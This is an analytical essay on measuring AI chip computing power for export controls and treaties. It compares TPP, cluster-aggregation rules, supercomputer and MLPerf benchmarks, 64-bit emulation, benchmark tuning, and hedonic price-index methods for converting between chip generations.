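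These are good reasons for analysts to keep separate profiles when they forecast computing power, but weaker reasons to write separate units into law. Officials would have to define each class of chip, and designers would have an incentive to design chips for the class with the most generous limit. Adjusted peak performance had this problem with only two classes.

Some of the differences are also smaller than they look. FuriosaAI's chips work with tensor contractions, a general form of matrix multiplication. These consist of multiplications and additions, which TPP counts in the usual way. Supporters of separate measures argue that an operation on such a chip does more work for each byte of data, but that means more operations per byte, which the roofline rule already accounts for. On-die memory is a real gap in the January rule, but one extra definition would fix most of it.

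### What counts as one machine

Limits on total computing power need a rule for which chips to add together. US governments have used three such rules since 2022. All three are more complete than the old MTOPS rules, which left out computers connected by a local network.

The October 2022 export rules restricted shipments of chips for use in a Chinese "supercomputer", defined as a system that could perform at least 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, or twice that in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet. That is enough room for 400 racks. The volume limit served as a proxy for interconnect, since machines close together usually have fast links.

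A physical boundary is easy to check from a floor plan. But the speed part of the definition suits AI poorly, because it counts only 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. An H100 performs 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second and a B200 about 40 trillion, so a supercomputer requires around 1,500 H100s but 2,500 of the newer and much more capable B200s. The definition is also unclear on whether Nvidia's TF32 format, which stores numbers in 32 bits but uses only 19 of them when it multiplies, counts as 32-bit arithmetic. If it does, about 400 H100s are enough.

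President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second and, as Ansari notes, had networking of more than 100 gigabits per second. The order applied to machines in a single data centre and counted indirect connections, so two machines both linked to a third belonged to the same cluster.

The order's network threshold of 100 gigabits per second is only 12.5 gigabytes per second. Builders of H100 clusters typically gave each chip a connection four times as fast, so nearly any cluster built for AI and large enough to report would have met the threshold. The order also didn't specify whether the figure applied to one cable, one machine or the whole network. A fixed network speed becomes less useful as equipment improves, as happened with the one in the MTOPS formula.

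Neither the 2022 nor the 2023 definition would count two distant buildings that work together as one machine. Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*, reports that WhiteFibre now sells a system connecting two data centres 83 kilometres apart over 12 strands of optical fibre, which customers see as a single cluster. Light travels that distance in fibre in about 0.4 milliseconds.

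### Linked data centres

In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a remote-access rule that defines a machine by how its parts work together. The rule covers computing power that companies based in China and other restricted countries get from one data centre or from several "linked data centers". Its threshold is 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

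| Definition | Which machines to add together | Threshold in H100s | Approximate TPP | Two linked sites 83 km apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Supercomputer", 2022 | Those within 41,600 cubic feet | 1,500, by 64-bit speed | 24 million | Two machines |
| Executive order, 2023 | Those in one data centre on a network above 100 Gbit/s | 101,100 at 16 bits; 50,500 at 8 bits | 1.6 billion; 800 million | Two machines |
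| Remote-access rule, 2026 | Those in one data centre or in linked ones | 760 | 12 million | One machine, if they operate as a unified whole |

The new remote-access rule has a far lower threshold than the executive order, but it counts only the computing power that goes to restricted customers, while the earlier definitions counted that of the whole machine. An operator with 100,000 H100s could therefore rent 700 of them to Chinese companies without reaching the threshold.

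Defining linked sites by how they work is better than defining them by distance or by a network speed that will soon be out of date. WhiteFibre's pair of data centres would fit such a definition well. But big cloud companies routinely balance work and copy data between sites so that their services survive a power cut. On a broad reading, much of a cloud company's network could therefore count as a single machine, even if nobody could train a model across it. A narrow reading might leave out two sites that are used for one training run but don't copy each other's data.

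Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to work out whether the rule would count those sites together, and to consider keeping equipment that serves Chinese customers separate. It also suggests that the industry consider submitting comments on the threshold and the method of aggregation.

Those comments could also address which customers' computing power to add together. The bureau's introduction to the rule refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to "companies". Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* uses the singular in describing the threshold, and Morrison Foerster uses the plural. Suppose five unrelated Chinese companies each rent 3,000,000 TPP in the same building. Each is far below the threshold, but their total exceeds it by a quarter. Morrison Foerster's advice about separating equipment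 makes most sense if the rule counts the total for all such customers.

The bureau also exempts computing used for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media or products in online shops. The same chips can run a recommender one day and train a language model the next, so an operator needs to know what its customers are doing as well as how many chips they rent. The rule also applies when an operator starts serving restricted customers after the chips have arrived. Operators that were already above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

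The threshold limits speed, so the total computation it allows depends on how long the chips run. At 40 percent utilisation and 16-bit precision, 760 H100s perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, just below the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk. At 8-bit precision they perform twice as many. A customer could therefore train a fairly large model without the operator needing a licence, though training would take far longer than it does for leading developers.

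The total also leaves out memory. An operator reaches 12 million TPP with the same number of H200s as H100s, although the H200s have 43 percent more memory bandwidth and can serve considerably more users. TPP's uncertainty about compressed data makes the total uncertain too. Nvidia sells its Rubin chips in racks of 72, each with a TPP of 10.1 million at the training speed Nvidia gives and 14.4 million at the higher speed it gives for inference. A single rack is therefore over the threshold only if the bureau accepts the inference speed as the dense rate.

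The January rule caps exports of each chip model to China at half the aggregate TPP that American customers have bought of that model. If American customers had bought 200,000 H200s, 100,000 more could go to China. Those chips would total 1.6 billion TPP, over 130 times the remote-access threshold. Because the cap compares chips of the same model, it amounts to counting chips, and any fault in TPP cancels out.

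Training spread over many sites weakens any limit that applies to one site at a time. Counting each customer's computing power across every data centre it rents from would avoid the need to define a link between buildings. According to Ansari, cloud companies already record most of what such a count requires, including chip type, hours used and network layout. But each company's records cover only its own customers, and none cover chips that a developer owns. Someone would have to combine the records of competing companies in different countries, and no government has set up a system for that.

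## Using a benchmark instead of peak speed

Total processing performance (TPP) comes from a manufacturer's data sheet. A benchmark-based unit would come from a clock. Every machine runs the same job, and its score is a fixed amount of work divided by the time the job took:

score = credited work / measured time

Slow memory, weak links between chips and inefficient software all make a benchmark take longer to run, so its score reflects limits that peak speed leaves out. But someone has to choose the benchmark task and write rules for running it. US export officials considered the LINPACK benchmark around 2000 but kept formulas based on specifications. Supercomputer owners have ranked their machines by LINPACK since 1993 and have argued about the results for much of that time.

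### LINPACK and the TOP500

Twice a year, the TOP500 list ranks the world's fastest supercomputers by their speed on High-Performance Linpack (HPL), the version of LINPACK for large parallel machines. Each machine solves n linear equations in n unknowns, with random numbers as coefficients. Its owner usually chooses an n large enough to fill most of the memory, because larger problems keep the arithmetic units busier.

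In its call for entries, TOP500 (2026) prescribes the method, which is LU factorisation with partial pivoting. The program rewrites the table of coefficients as the product of two triangular tables, from which it can work out the unknowns one after another. It reorders the rows along the way to avoid dividing by tiny numbers. Every entrant gets credit for the same number of operations:

credited operations = (2/3)n³ + a smaller term that grows with n²

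For 1,000 equations the main term is 667 million, so a computer that solves them in a hundredth of a second scores about 67 billion FLOP/s.

According to Dongarra's *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026), the current leader, a Chinese machine called LineShine, solved 37.6 million equations. The coefficients take up 11.3 of the machine's roughly 13 petabytes of memory. Its score of 2.198 exaflop/s (an exaflop/s is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s) implies that the run lasted about four and a half hours, while drawing about 40 megawatts.

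Because the credit is fixed, the rules have to ban faster algorithms. Strassen's method multiplies matrices with seven block multiplications instead of the usual eight, and nesting it three levels deep saves a third of the multiplications. A program that used it would finish sooner and still get credit for operations it never performed. HPC Challenge, another set of supercomputer tests, lets entrants substitute algorithms if a committee approves, but it bans Strassen's method in HPL for the same reason.

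The TOP500 also requires full 64-bit floating-point arithmetic throughout. Entrants may not solve the equations in lower precision and then refine the answer, or use integers to emulate floating-point arithmetic in software. HPL therefore measures how fast a machine performs one prescribed kind of arithmetic, and many machines could solve the same equations faster using methods the rules forbid.

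### HPCG and HPL-MxP

HPL spends most of its time multiplying large matrices. It uses each number many times after fetching it, so it hardly tests the memory. Many scientific simulations, however, use each number only a few times per fetch. HPCG (2024) describes its benchmark, the High-Performance Conjugate Gradient test, as a complement to HPL. The test solves equations in which each unknown depends only on its neighbours in a three-dimensional grid. Nearly all the coefficients are zero, and the program stores only the nonzero ones.

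Each stored coefficient and its position take up about 12 bytes and need two operations, or a sixth of an operation per byte. LineShine has 45,360 processors, each with about 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. By the roofline rule, they can reach at most about 30 petaflop/s (thousandths of an exaflop/s) on such a problem. The machine's actual HPCG score is 22 petaflop/s, less than 1 percent of its peak, so HPCG mostly tests memory bandwidth.

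The third benchmark, HPL-MxP, is designed to reflect the shorter numbers used in AI. *HPL-MxP Benchmark* (Dongarra and Luszczek, 2025) describes how the program factorises the table in low precision to get a rough answer, then corrects it step by step. The corrected answer must pass an error test based on 64-bit arithmetic. The entrant still gets credit for (2/3)n³ operations, although most of them were on short numbers.

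The table gives scores in petaflop/s. LineShine's HPL and HPCG scores are on the November 2026 list, whose top ten is unchanged according to TOP500 (2026). The HPL-MxP scores are from the June ranking, as IT-Online reported them, and the other HPCG scores are from TOP500's *HPCG* (2026).

| Machine | HPL | HPCG | HPL-MxP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | 2,198 | 22.0 | 7,920 |
| El Capitan (US) | 1,809 | 17.4 | 16,700 |
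| Frontier (US) | 1,353 | 14.1 | 11,400 |
| Aurora (US) | 1,012 | 5.6 | 11,600 |

The supercomputer LineShine scores 360 times as high on its best benchmark as on its worst. In Dongarra's report, LineShine and the supercomputer El Capitan have almost the same peak speed, about 2.7 exaflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic. LineShine is 22 percent faster on the HPL benchmark, but El Capitan is more than twice as fast on HPL-MxP. LineShine has no separate AI accelerators, and its processors are only four times as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 64-bit ones. A legal limit of 2 exaflop/s on HPL would cover LineShine but not El Capitan, while a limit of 10 exaflop/s on HPL-MxP would do the reverse.

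Of the three benchmarks, HPL-MxP is the closest fit for AI rules, but its score depends heavily on the number of bits used. Lockwood notes in *HPL MxP* that the low-precision stage takes up nearly all the time in a large run, so halving the number of bits roughly doubles the score for the same problem. In 2025 a Japanese machine, ABCI 3.0, held both sixth and tenth place because its operators had run the test once in 8 bits and once in 16. The organisers have since set a minimum of 16 bits. This keeps the ranking consistent, but the score now leaves out the speed of 8-bit hardware, which developers now use for training.

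### Machines missing from the list

Submitting a machine to the TOP500 list is voluntary. In November 2012 the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois declined to submit Blue Waters, a new machine that would probably have ranked near the top. William Kramer, the project's deputy director, argued that the list encourages buyers to skimp on memory and storage to buy more arithmetic speed. The centre had promised its funder sustained speed on real scientific programs, and it tested the machine with about a dozen of them instead of the TOP500 benchmark.

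According to HPCwire's *ISC 2024 Takeaways* (2024), the computer scientist Katherine Yelick said that nobody should use the list to buy or design machines, but she would keep it because a single benchmark lets people look back over decades of exponential growth. Running a dozen real programs gives a better picture of one machine, but the programs change as science changes, and few other owners would run the same ones.

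The lack of Chinese machines is a bigger gap. China had 228 machines on the list in November 2019 and has 18 now, against 163 for the United States, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Chinese centres stopped submitting new machines around 2021. In April 2021 the US government put seven Chinese supercomputing organisations on its export blacklist, including the Shenzhen centre that now houses LineShine, and outside observers have mostly attributed the lack of submissions to fear of more sanctions. This makes the Chinese figures nearly useless for tracking national computing power. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) noted that China was known to have several exascale-class machines that weren't on the list.

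LineShine's appearance in June 2026 has done little to change this, since no other big Chinese system has followed, and its operators haven't disclosed who makes its processors.

Lockwood (2025) writes in *SC'25 recap* that AI companies and the largest cloud providers "never started submitting". This is slightly exaggerated, since Microsoft and a few others have entered machines, but the biggest AI clusters are absent. A law could compel the companies within its reach to run a benchmark, but not their foreign rivals. Analysts can, however, estimate the peak speed of a foreign cluster from the number and type of its chips.

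### Whether emulated 64-bit arithmetic should count

Nvidia has been giving less of each chip to 64-bit circuits and more to circuits for the shorter number formats that AI uses. Scientists can recover much of the lost speed with the Ozaki scheme, a family of methods that build long multiplications out of short ones. Suppose a machine can multiply only two-digit numbers and has to work out 1,234 × 5,678. It splits the first number into 12 and 34 and the second into 56 and 78, multiplies each piece of the first by each piece of the second, shifts the four products into place and adds them to get the exact answer, 7,006,652.

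Chips do the same with whole matrices. According to an Nvidia talk (Bayraktar, 2025), a 32-bit result takes nine short multiplications, and a 64-bit result takes a variable number. A newer version, Ozaki II, works with the remainders left after dividing by several small numbers, and needs fewer multiplications. *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (Hoefler, 2026) reports that such schemes ran up to 83 times as fast as native 64-bit arithmetic on Nvidia's B300. The ratio is so high partly because the B300's 64-bit hardware is slow, at about 1.3 trillion operations per second.

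The dispute is partly commercial. Nvidia's Rubin performs 33 trillion 64-bit operations per second in hardware and 200 trillion by emulation, according to TechBriefly (2026). AMD (2026) expects more than 200 trillion from the hardware of its MI430X and advertises this as over six times Rubin's speed, a lead that disappears if emulated operations count.

The two companies disagree mainly about how much scientific work consists of multiplying large dense matrices, which is what the scheme speeds up. NVIDIA (2026) says that many simulations, from chemistry to materials science, spend most of their time on this. AMD's Nicholas Malaya estimated in January 2026 that emulation does little for 60 to 70 percent of supercomputing workloads. *AMD touts the advantages of native FP64 for HPC* (Kampman, 2026) reports that by November AMD was saying that emulation suits less than 10 percent and triples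 memory use. Malaya's estimate implied that emulation could help 30 to 40 percent of workloads, so AMD has either lowered its estimate considerably in ten months or adopted a stricter test of which workloads are suitable.

How much emulation speeds up a program depends heavily on the share of its time the program spends on matrix multiplication. If emulation makes matrix multiplication six times as fast, a program that spends 10 percent of its time on it runs only about 9 percent faster, while one that spends 60 percent runs twice as fast.

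There is fairly good evidence that emulation is accurate for matrix multiplication itself. In 2025 Nvidia engineers tested a version that chooses the number of pieces to suit the data and switches to native arithmetic when it would need too many. It kept 64-bit accuracy on matrices designed to expose errors, and ran up to 2.3 times as fast as native arithmetic on a GB200. Malaya objects that good benchmark results may not carry over to physical simulations, whose equations are often much more sensitive to small errors. HPL is a lenient test of emulation's accuracy because its coefficients are random numbers of similar size, and emulation needs more pieces when the sizes vary widely.

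Satoshi Matsuoka, who directs the computing centre at Japan's RIKEN institute, sides with Nvidia. ServerNews' *FP64 — это не Святой Грааль* (2026) reports his argument that, for some workloads on newer Nvidia chips, 8-bit arithmetic with Ozaki II can reach 64-bit accuracy faster than 64-bit hardware can.

For now, the TOP500 doesn't accept emulated results, though Nvidia's HPL software includes an emulation mode based on 8-bit integers, according to *Nvidia and fp64?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum. Lockwood thinks the rule makes little sense because emulation reaches the same answer with the same accuracy in less time. The argument for the rule is that HPL scores are supposed to be rates of 64-bit operations, which an emulating chip doesn't perform.

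The rule's wording is also outdated, because it bans emulation "using integer arithmetic" while the newer schemes use 8-bit, 6-bit or 4-bit floating-point numbers. The general requirement for (2/3)n³ double-precision operations probably excludes those schemes too. The decision now belongs to a new steering committee, since the list moved to the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, in June 2026, according to ISC (2026).

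Export law has a similar problem. The 2022 definition of a supercomputer starts at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic. Reaching that threshold takes about 3,000 Rubin chips by their hardware speed, but only 500 if emulated operations count. A regulator worried about weapons simulation should count emulated operations for programs that multiply large matrices and ignore them for other programs, but no single score can do both. And if a law adopted the TOP500's version of HPL, a private committee could change a chip's legal score sixfold by amending one sentence of its rules.

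### Tuning to the test

The first LINPACK benchmark avoided some of these arguments by forbidding any change to the code. Entrants could only let the compiler optimise it, as R&D World explains. Scores therefore didn't depend on how well people rewrote the code, but they still depended on the compiler, which can also be tuned to a test.

In early 2024 the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry body whose tests buyers use to compare processors, marked more than 2,600 published results as non-compliant. The server makers had used an Intel compiler with an optimisation aimed at one program in the test suite, which converts XML documents. SPEC found that the compiler relied on advance knowledge of that program's code and data, and that the optimisation would help few other programs. Some of the compiler versions were two years old by then, so if export licences had depended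 on these scores, some machines would have been shipped abroad long before anyone found the problem.

Owners also tune whole machines. In 2025 the German supercomputer JUPITER reached 1.000184 exaflop/s, just enough to count as Europe's first exascale system. Lockwood says that the run used all 5,884 nodes for a little over two hours, and that real users are unlikely ever to do the same because some nodes are usually out of order.

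The TOP500 tries to limit such behaviour. It disqualifies machines built mainly to do well on LINPACK, and it contacts the owners of a random sample of systems to check their entries. Under its terms, decisions about inclusion and rank are at the operator's discretion and "not subject to judicial review". A regulator that fines companies has less freedom. Under the AI Act, for example, the EU's Court of Justice can review the Commission's fines.

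All these safeguards are designed for entrants who want a high score. A company facing a legal limit wants a low one, and can easily get it by leaving out an optimisation, picking an awkward problem size or using last year's software. Nobody could prove that it had done so on purpose. TPP is much less vulnerable to this tactic, because it uses the highest speed the manufacturer claims, and manufacturers want to advertise a high speed.

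### A training test as a legal unit

MLPerf Training is the best-known benchmark for AI training. Researchers and companies started it in 2018, and the industry consortium MLCommons now runs it. Entrants train a model on set data until it reaches a set quality, and the score is the time this takes. In the main division, they must all use the same reference model. Because training involves chance, they run the test several times, drop the fastest and slowest results, and average the rest.

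Scoring chips by the time they take to train a model to a set quality handles number formats more neatly than any weighting by bit length. An entrant may train in 16, 8 or 4 bits. If 4-bit training needs more tokens to learn as much, the run takes longer, so the chip gets credit for its short operations only as far as they contribute to learning. Memory and interconnect likewise count only as far as they shorten the run. This measure is close to ideal for export controls.

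The entrants, mostly chip makers, server makers and cloud companies, run the test on their own machines and then review one another's code and logs. The rules forbid software that detects the benchmark and behaves differently, and entrants may adopt a rival's better training settings during the review. If the scores had legal force, rivals would still have a motive to check them, because a competitor could win a licence with an understated score. A regulator could use that motive by letting anyone submit a result for a chip and using the fastest valid result.

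A chip's benchmark score would rise after it went on sale as its software improved. In 2024 Nvidia reported that better software had let 512 H100s complete the GPT-3 test 27 percent faster than a year earlier. At that rate, a chip that scored 10 percent below a limit when it was exported would be 14 percent above it a year later. The regulator could fix the score at the date of sale, but then the manufacturer would have a reason to hold back its best software until after the sale. The regulator could instead leave a margin for future software, but it would have to guess how large that margin should be.

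The score also depends on the size of the cluster. In 2023, 3,584 H100s finished the GPT-3 test in 10.9 minutes, and later that year 10,752 finished it in 3.9. Three times as many chips gave 2.8 times the speed, even with some help from newer software. A limit on single chips would have to specify how many chips to test together and on what network, or the manufacturer could choose a cluster size that made its chip look slow.

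New chips are harder still to benchmark. A designer can calculate a chip's TPP years before production and know whether it will need a licence, but measuring training time requires working chips and software tuned for them. MLPerf accepts "preview" results for hardware that will be available within about six months, which is far too late for a design decision. Some makers also wait a long time before taking part. AMD began selling its MI300X in late 2023 but submitted no MLPerf training results until June 2025, so an official who needed a score would have waited a year and a half. Making the test compulsory would fix that, though a small company might need months of engineering to get a fair result.

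The reference model will also go out of date. HPL has used the same problem for decades because owners can increase its size, n. MLPerf, by contrast, added GPT-3 in 2023 and replaced it with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B two years later. Both are dense models. Many leading models are now mixtures of experts, which require chips to exchange more data during training, so a dense reference model underrates chips with fast links. If the law kept an old model, the score would reflect real training less and less, and manufacturers would stop tuning their software for that model. Replacing the model would change every score, and possibly the ranking of the chips, so the regulator would have to run both tests in parallel for a while and work out a conversion, as particle physicists did when they changed their benchmark.

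MLPerf-style tests are therefore a poor trigger for a legal duty but could be a good check on a formula. The Bureau of Industry and Security has already used a benchmark this way, when it looked at LINPACK results to choose the weights in adjusted peak performance. The laboratories that check chips' stated figures under its January 2026 rule could also time a short training run. If a chip finished the run much faster than others with the same TPP, the bureau would have evidence for changing the formula. Exporters could keep calculating their scores from specifications in the meantime.

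## Converting between chip generations with price-index methods

Any limit that stays in force beyond one generation of chips needs a conversion factor for the next. If a treaty allows a company 1,000 H100s, someone has to decide how many B200s are equivalent. Price statisticians have a similar problem. This year's computer may cost as much as last year's and do far more, so they have to work out how much of the price reflects the improvement before they can tell whether computers got cheaper. Economists have built price indexes that adjust for such improvements since the 1960s. The results often differ, for reasons that also matter to a regulator.

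### A worked example with three chips

The simplest method is the matched-model index, which averages the price changes of all models that have a price in both of two periods. It holds quality constant by comparing each model only with itself, but a new model does not affect the index until its second period on sale.

The example below uses the midpoints of Epoch AI's estimated ranges for what Nvidia receives per chip. The H100 price also covers H200s, and the B200 price is for chips in larger systems, where they run about 10 percent faster than the speeds shown in the table.

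| Chip | Price in 2023 | Price in 2025 | Trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits | Trillion FLOP/s in shortest floating-point format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | $12,200 | – | 312 | 312 |
| H100 | $30,700 | $25,600 | 989 | 1,979 |
| B200 | – | $37,200 | 2,250 | 9,000 |

Only the H100 has a price in both years. Its price fell by 17 percent, so the matched-model index also falls by 17 percent. The index leaves out the B200, which had 2.3 times the H100's 16-bit speed and cost 45 percent more.

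A hedonic regression uses all four prices. It estimates how much of the difference between them goes with measured characteristics, here just speed, and treats what is left between the years as the change in price:

ln(price) = a + b × ln(speed) + d × (1 for 2025 prices, 0 for 2023 prices) + error

The coefficient b is the percentage by which price rises when speed rises by 1 percent, and d is the change in the natural logarithm of price between the two years at constant speed. With 16-bit speeds, the best fit has b = 0.68 and d = −0.21. A chip with twice the speed therefore costs about 60 percent more in the same year, and the price of a given speed falls by about 19 percent between the two years (e^−0.21 ≈ 0.81).

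A third approach is to divide each price by the chip's speed and compare the averages. This is the same regression with b fixed at 1, which assumes that a chip twice as fast is worth twice as much.

| Method | Price change, using 16-bit speed | Price change, using shortest format |
|---|---|---|
| Matched model | −17% | −17% |
| Hedonic regression | −19% | −18% |
| Price divided by speed | −41% | −70% |

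The hedonic result hardly depends on the number format. A B200 equals 2.3 H100s by 16-bit speed and 4.5 by speed in the shortest format, but the estimated b is lower when the speeds are further apart, 0.40 instead of 0.68, and the two changes nearly cancel. With either format, the regression implies that buyers value a B200 as much as about 1.8 H100s. That is convenient for a price statistician, but a regulator can't use the regression to choose a format.

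Four prices are far too few for a serious estimate. One sign of this is that the 2023 prices alone give a b of 0.80, while the 2025 prices alone give 0.45, so a single value for both years fits neither.

Statisticians handle this with a chained index. They run a separate comparison for each pair of neighbouring years, each with its own b, and multiply the results. If prices fall 10 percent in the first year and 20 percent in the second, the chained index ends at 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent of its starting value. But each link needs enough products. If we chain the example through 2024 using only Epoch AI's H100 price for that year, $28,200, the H100 alone determines both links and the answer returns to 17 percent.

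### How US statistics began to adjust computer prices

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) traces the economics of the computer to a 1967 study by Gregory Chow. Chow explained computer prices from 1955 to 1965 by three characteristics: multiplication time, memory size and memory access time.

Official statisticians took almost two decades to follow. Until December 1985, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, assumed that computer prices didn't change. It then adopted quality-adjusted indexes developed with IBM, and in 1986 Rosanne Cole and five co-authors published the method for processors and several kinds of peripheral equipment. In *The Postwar Evolution of Computer Prices*, Gordon (1987) extended hedonic indexes back to 1951, partly with data from Chow and from Ellen Dulberger, one of Cole's co-authors.

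Cole and co-authors worried that mainframe prices were unreliable, because IBM didn't always reprice old machines when better ones appeared and its list prices might leave out discounts. They therefore favoured using each mainframe's price only from the period when it came out. The same concern about prices arose with Intel's processors two decades later.

### A trillionfold gain, and a check for drift

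Nordhaus wanted a series long enough to compare modern computers with human clerks. He defined one unit as the computing power of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80. He then chained different measures as machines improved: addition time for early calculators, formulas that include memory and word length for computers up to the 1970s, and benchmarks after that. Performance improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard used.

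A chain that long could easily have drifted, so Nordhaus checked it by comparing a 1.7 GHz Dell computer directly with manual calculation. The Dell did 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. The direct comparison put it at 4.7 × 10¹¹ times a person's speed, about 15 percent above the chained index's figure of 4.1 × 10¹¹. That gap is small for an index that had changed measures several times. However, the test covers only simple arithmetic, and no clerk could have attempted most of the tasks in the later benchmarks.

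These performance-based prices fell much faster than the official ones. The BEA's official index for computers and peripherals fell 17.8 percent a year after inflation between 1990 and 2004. Nordhaus's price of computing power fell about 44 percent a year between 1990 and 2002 (57.5 percent in logarithmic terms). In academic hedonic studies of personal computers in the 1990s, prices fell 37 to 38 percent a year.

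Part of the gap arises because the processor is only part of what people buy. It accounted for $218 of the $809 price of a Dell desktop in late 2005. The rest went on disk drives, software, the case and other components, which probably got cheaper more slowly. Nordhaus also criticises the official indexes for valuing components instead of results. A government regression for desktops, designed in 1999 and dropped after 2003, included clock speed, memory, disk size and whether the machine came with speakers, but no benchmark score.

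Later work suggests that the long decline in the cost of computation didn't stop in the 2000s. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, include new types of chips and cloud computing, and find that the cost kept falling rapidly until the mid-2010s, when the decline slowed.

### How the method changed Intel's price decline

*How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) best demonstrates how much the method matters. It compares hedonic indexes for Intel's desktop processors from 2000 to 2013 with the official Producer Price Index (PPI), which uses matched models. One set of hedonic regressions controlled for quality with SPEC benchmark scores, and the other used technical characteristics such as clock speed, number of cores and cache memory. The table gives average annual price changes.

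| Index | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPI (matched models) | −48% | −26% | −6% |
| Hedonic, technical characteristics, early prices | −41% | −18% | −14% |
| Hedonic, benchmark scores, all prices | −40% | −42% | −27% |
| Hedonic, benchmark scores, early prices | −42% | −46% | −42% |

The indexes gave similar results in the first period but very different ones in the last. Over the four years from 2009, prices fell by a total of 22 percent according to the PPI, 45 percent according to the regression on technical characteristics, and 89 percent according to the index that Byrne and colleagues prefer (bottom row).

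The PPI's decline slowed because Intel mostly stopped cutting the list prices of its older chips. Every desktop processor released in 2000 and 2001 got a price cut within a year, but only about 20 percent of those released between 2010 and 2012 did. A matched-model index measures only these price cuts, so it left out the improvement that came with each new chip. Even the average list price of new chips, with no adjustment for quality, fell 11 percent a year over the whole period.

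The characteristics-based index failed for a different reason. Until about 2004, faster chips had higher clock speeds. Then heat became a problem, and Intel improved performance by adding cores and redesigning them. The regression included the number of cores, but its estimate of quality still followed clock speed closely and stayed flat from 2010 to 2013, while benchmark scores kept rising.

This could happen to any compute unit calculated from chip specifications. The formula can fit one decade's chips very well because the characteristic it measures happens to rise with performance. When designers then find another way to improve their chips, the formula does not measure the gain.

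Byrne and colleagues also had to handle SPEC's replacement of its benchmark suite in 2006, which their chained index made easy. They used the old suite for every pair of years up to 2005–2006 and the new one from 2006–2007 onwards, so they never had to convert scores between suites. A regulator could track how fast chips improve in the same way, but would still need a conversion for a fixed legal limit, because the same number has to apply to old and new chips.

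### Three objections to using prices

Economists have raised three main objections to hedonic indexes, and all of them get more serious when the purpose is regulation.

In 2003 the economist Ariel Pakes argued that a hedonic coefficient doesn't measure what a characteristic is worth. A price consists of a cost plus a markup that depends on competing products, so the coefficients change whenever the competition does. In the results for Intel, a processor with 1 percent higher performance cost about 0.9 percent more in 2001–2002 but almost 4 percent more in 2004–2005. If a regulator had built conversion factors from those coefficients, a chip with twice the performance of an old one would have counted as 1.9 old chips in the first period and 15 in the second.

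Pakes's remedy is to estimate new coefficients for every period. Byrne and colleagues had benchmark scores for 177 chips, which was too few for that, so they compromised by using overlapping pairs of years. Good price-index methods can handle changing coefficients, but in a legal unit those changes would alter the status of chips that companies had already bought.

A regression can only adjust for the characteristics it includes. If it included only arithmetic speed, an H100 and an H200 would count as the same product, and the H200's higher price would count as inflation. Adding characteristics doesn't always help, because they tend to improve together and the regression can't separate their effects. In the regressions on Intel's specifications, the coefficients for power consumption and feature size were positive in some years and negative in others.

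Chip prices can fall because profit margins shrink or a shortage ends, even if the chips haven't improved. Aizcorbe (2002), in *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?*, found that Intel's markups on microprocessors shrank substantially during the 1990s, which explains part of the fall in prices. Nvidia's markups could shrink even more. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to produce, roughly a sixth of its selling price. Epoch AI is also less sure about H100 prices in 2023, when there was a widespread shortage.

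Export controls distort prices too. Nvidia made the H20 for Chinese buyers who couldn't legally get an H100. It has 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed but cost 43 percent as much in 2024, or nearly three times as much per operation. Some of that premium was probably due to the H20's fast memory, and some to the lack of legal alternatives. If the US government measured chips by price, its export controls would raise the H20's measured computing power.

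### A hedonic index for AI services

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) applies these methods to the prices companies charged for using AI models from January 2025 to July 2026. It combines 21,024 posted prices with a capability score for each model, estimated from 4,605 benchmark results. The matched-model index fell by about 7 percent a year, and the hedonic index by about 40 percent (95 percent interval, 10 to 59 percent). As with Intel, the old products barely changed in price, and nearly all the improvement came from new ones.

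The most useful finding for regulators comes from a check of the capability score. Zhu tested whether some benchmarks might have leaked into the models' training data and found six suspicious ones. Removing them left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998. Yet under two of the three statistical treatments, the annual rate of decline dropped by 0.40 and 0.51 in logarithmic terms, and 0.51 was the whole headline rate. (Under the headline treatment it dropped by only 0.17, which could be chance.)

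Nordhaus had found the same thing with ordinary computers. Two benchmarks, SYSmark98 and WorldBench, agreed closely on which of 30 machines were faster, with a correlation of 0.96. But over the 11 months in which the machines came out, performance per dollar grew at 38 percent a year by one benchmark and 24 percent by the other.

Rankings are therefore much more robust than distances. A ranking is enough for a rule that covers the 20 most advanced models. But limiting a buyer to the equivalent of 1,000 H100s requires measuring how much better one chip is than another, so two benchmarks that rank the chips in the same order can still give very different limits.

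### Replacing price with training speed

A price index measures value to buyers, while an export-control official wants to know how much training a buyer could do. The obvious fix is to keep the regression and change the variable on the left:

ln(training speed) = a + b₁ ln(peak FLOP/s) + b₂ ln(memory bandwidth) + b₃ ln(interconnect bandwidth) + year effects + error

Training speed could be defined as the number of times per year that a chip, as part of a cluster, would train a fixed model to a fixed quality. The year effects absorb software improvements that help every chip. These effects cancel when the regulator compares two chips in the same year, and the ratio of the chips' predicted speeds is the conversion factor. Profit margins and shortages no longer affect the conversion factor.

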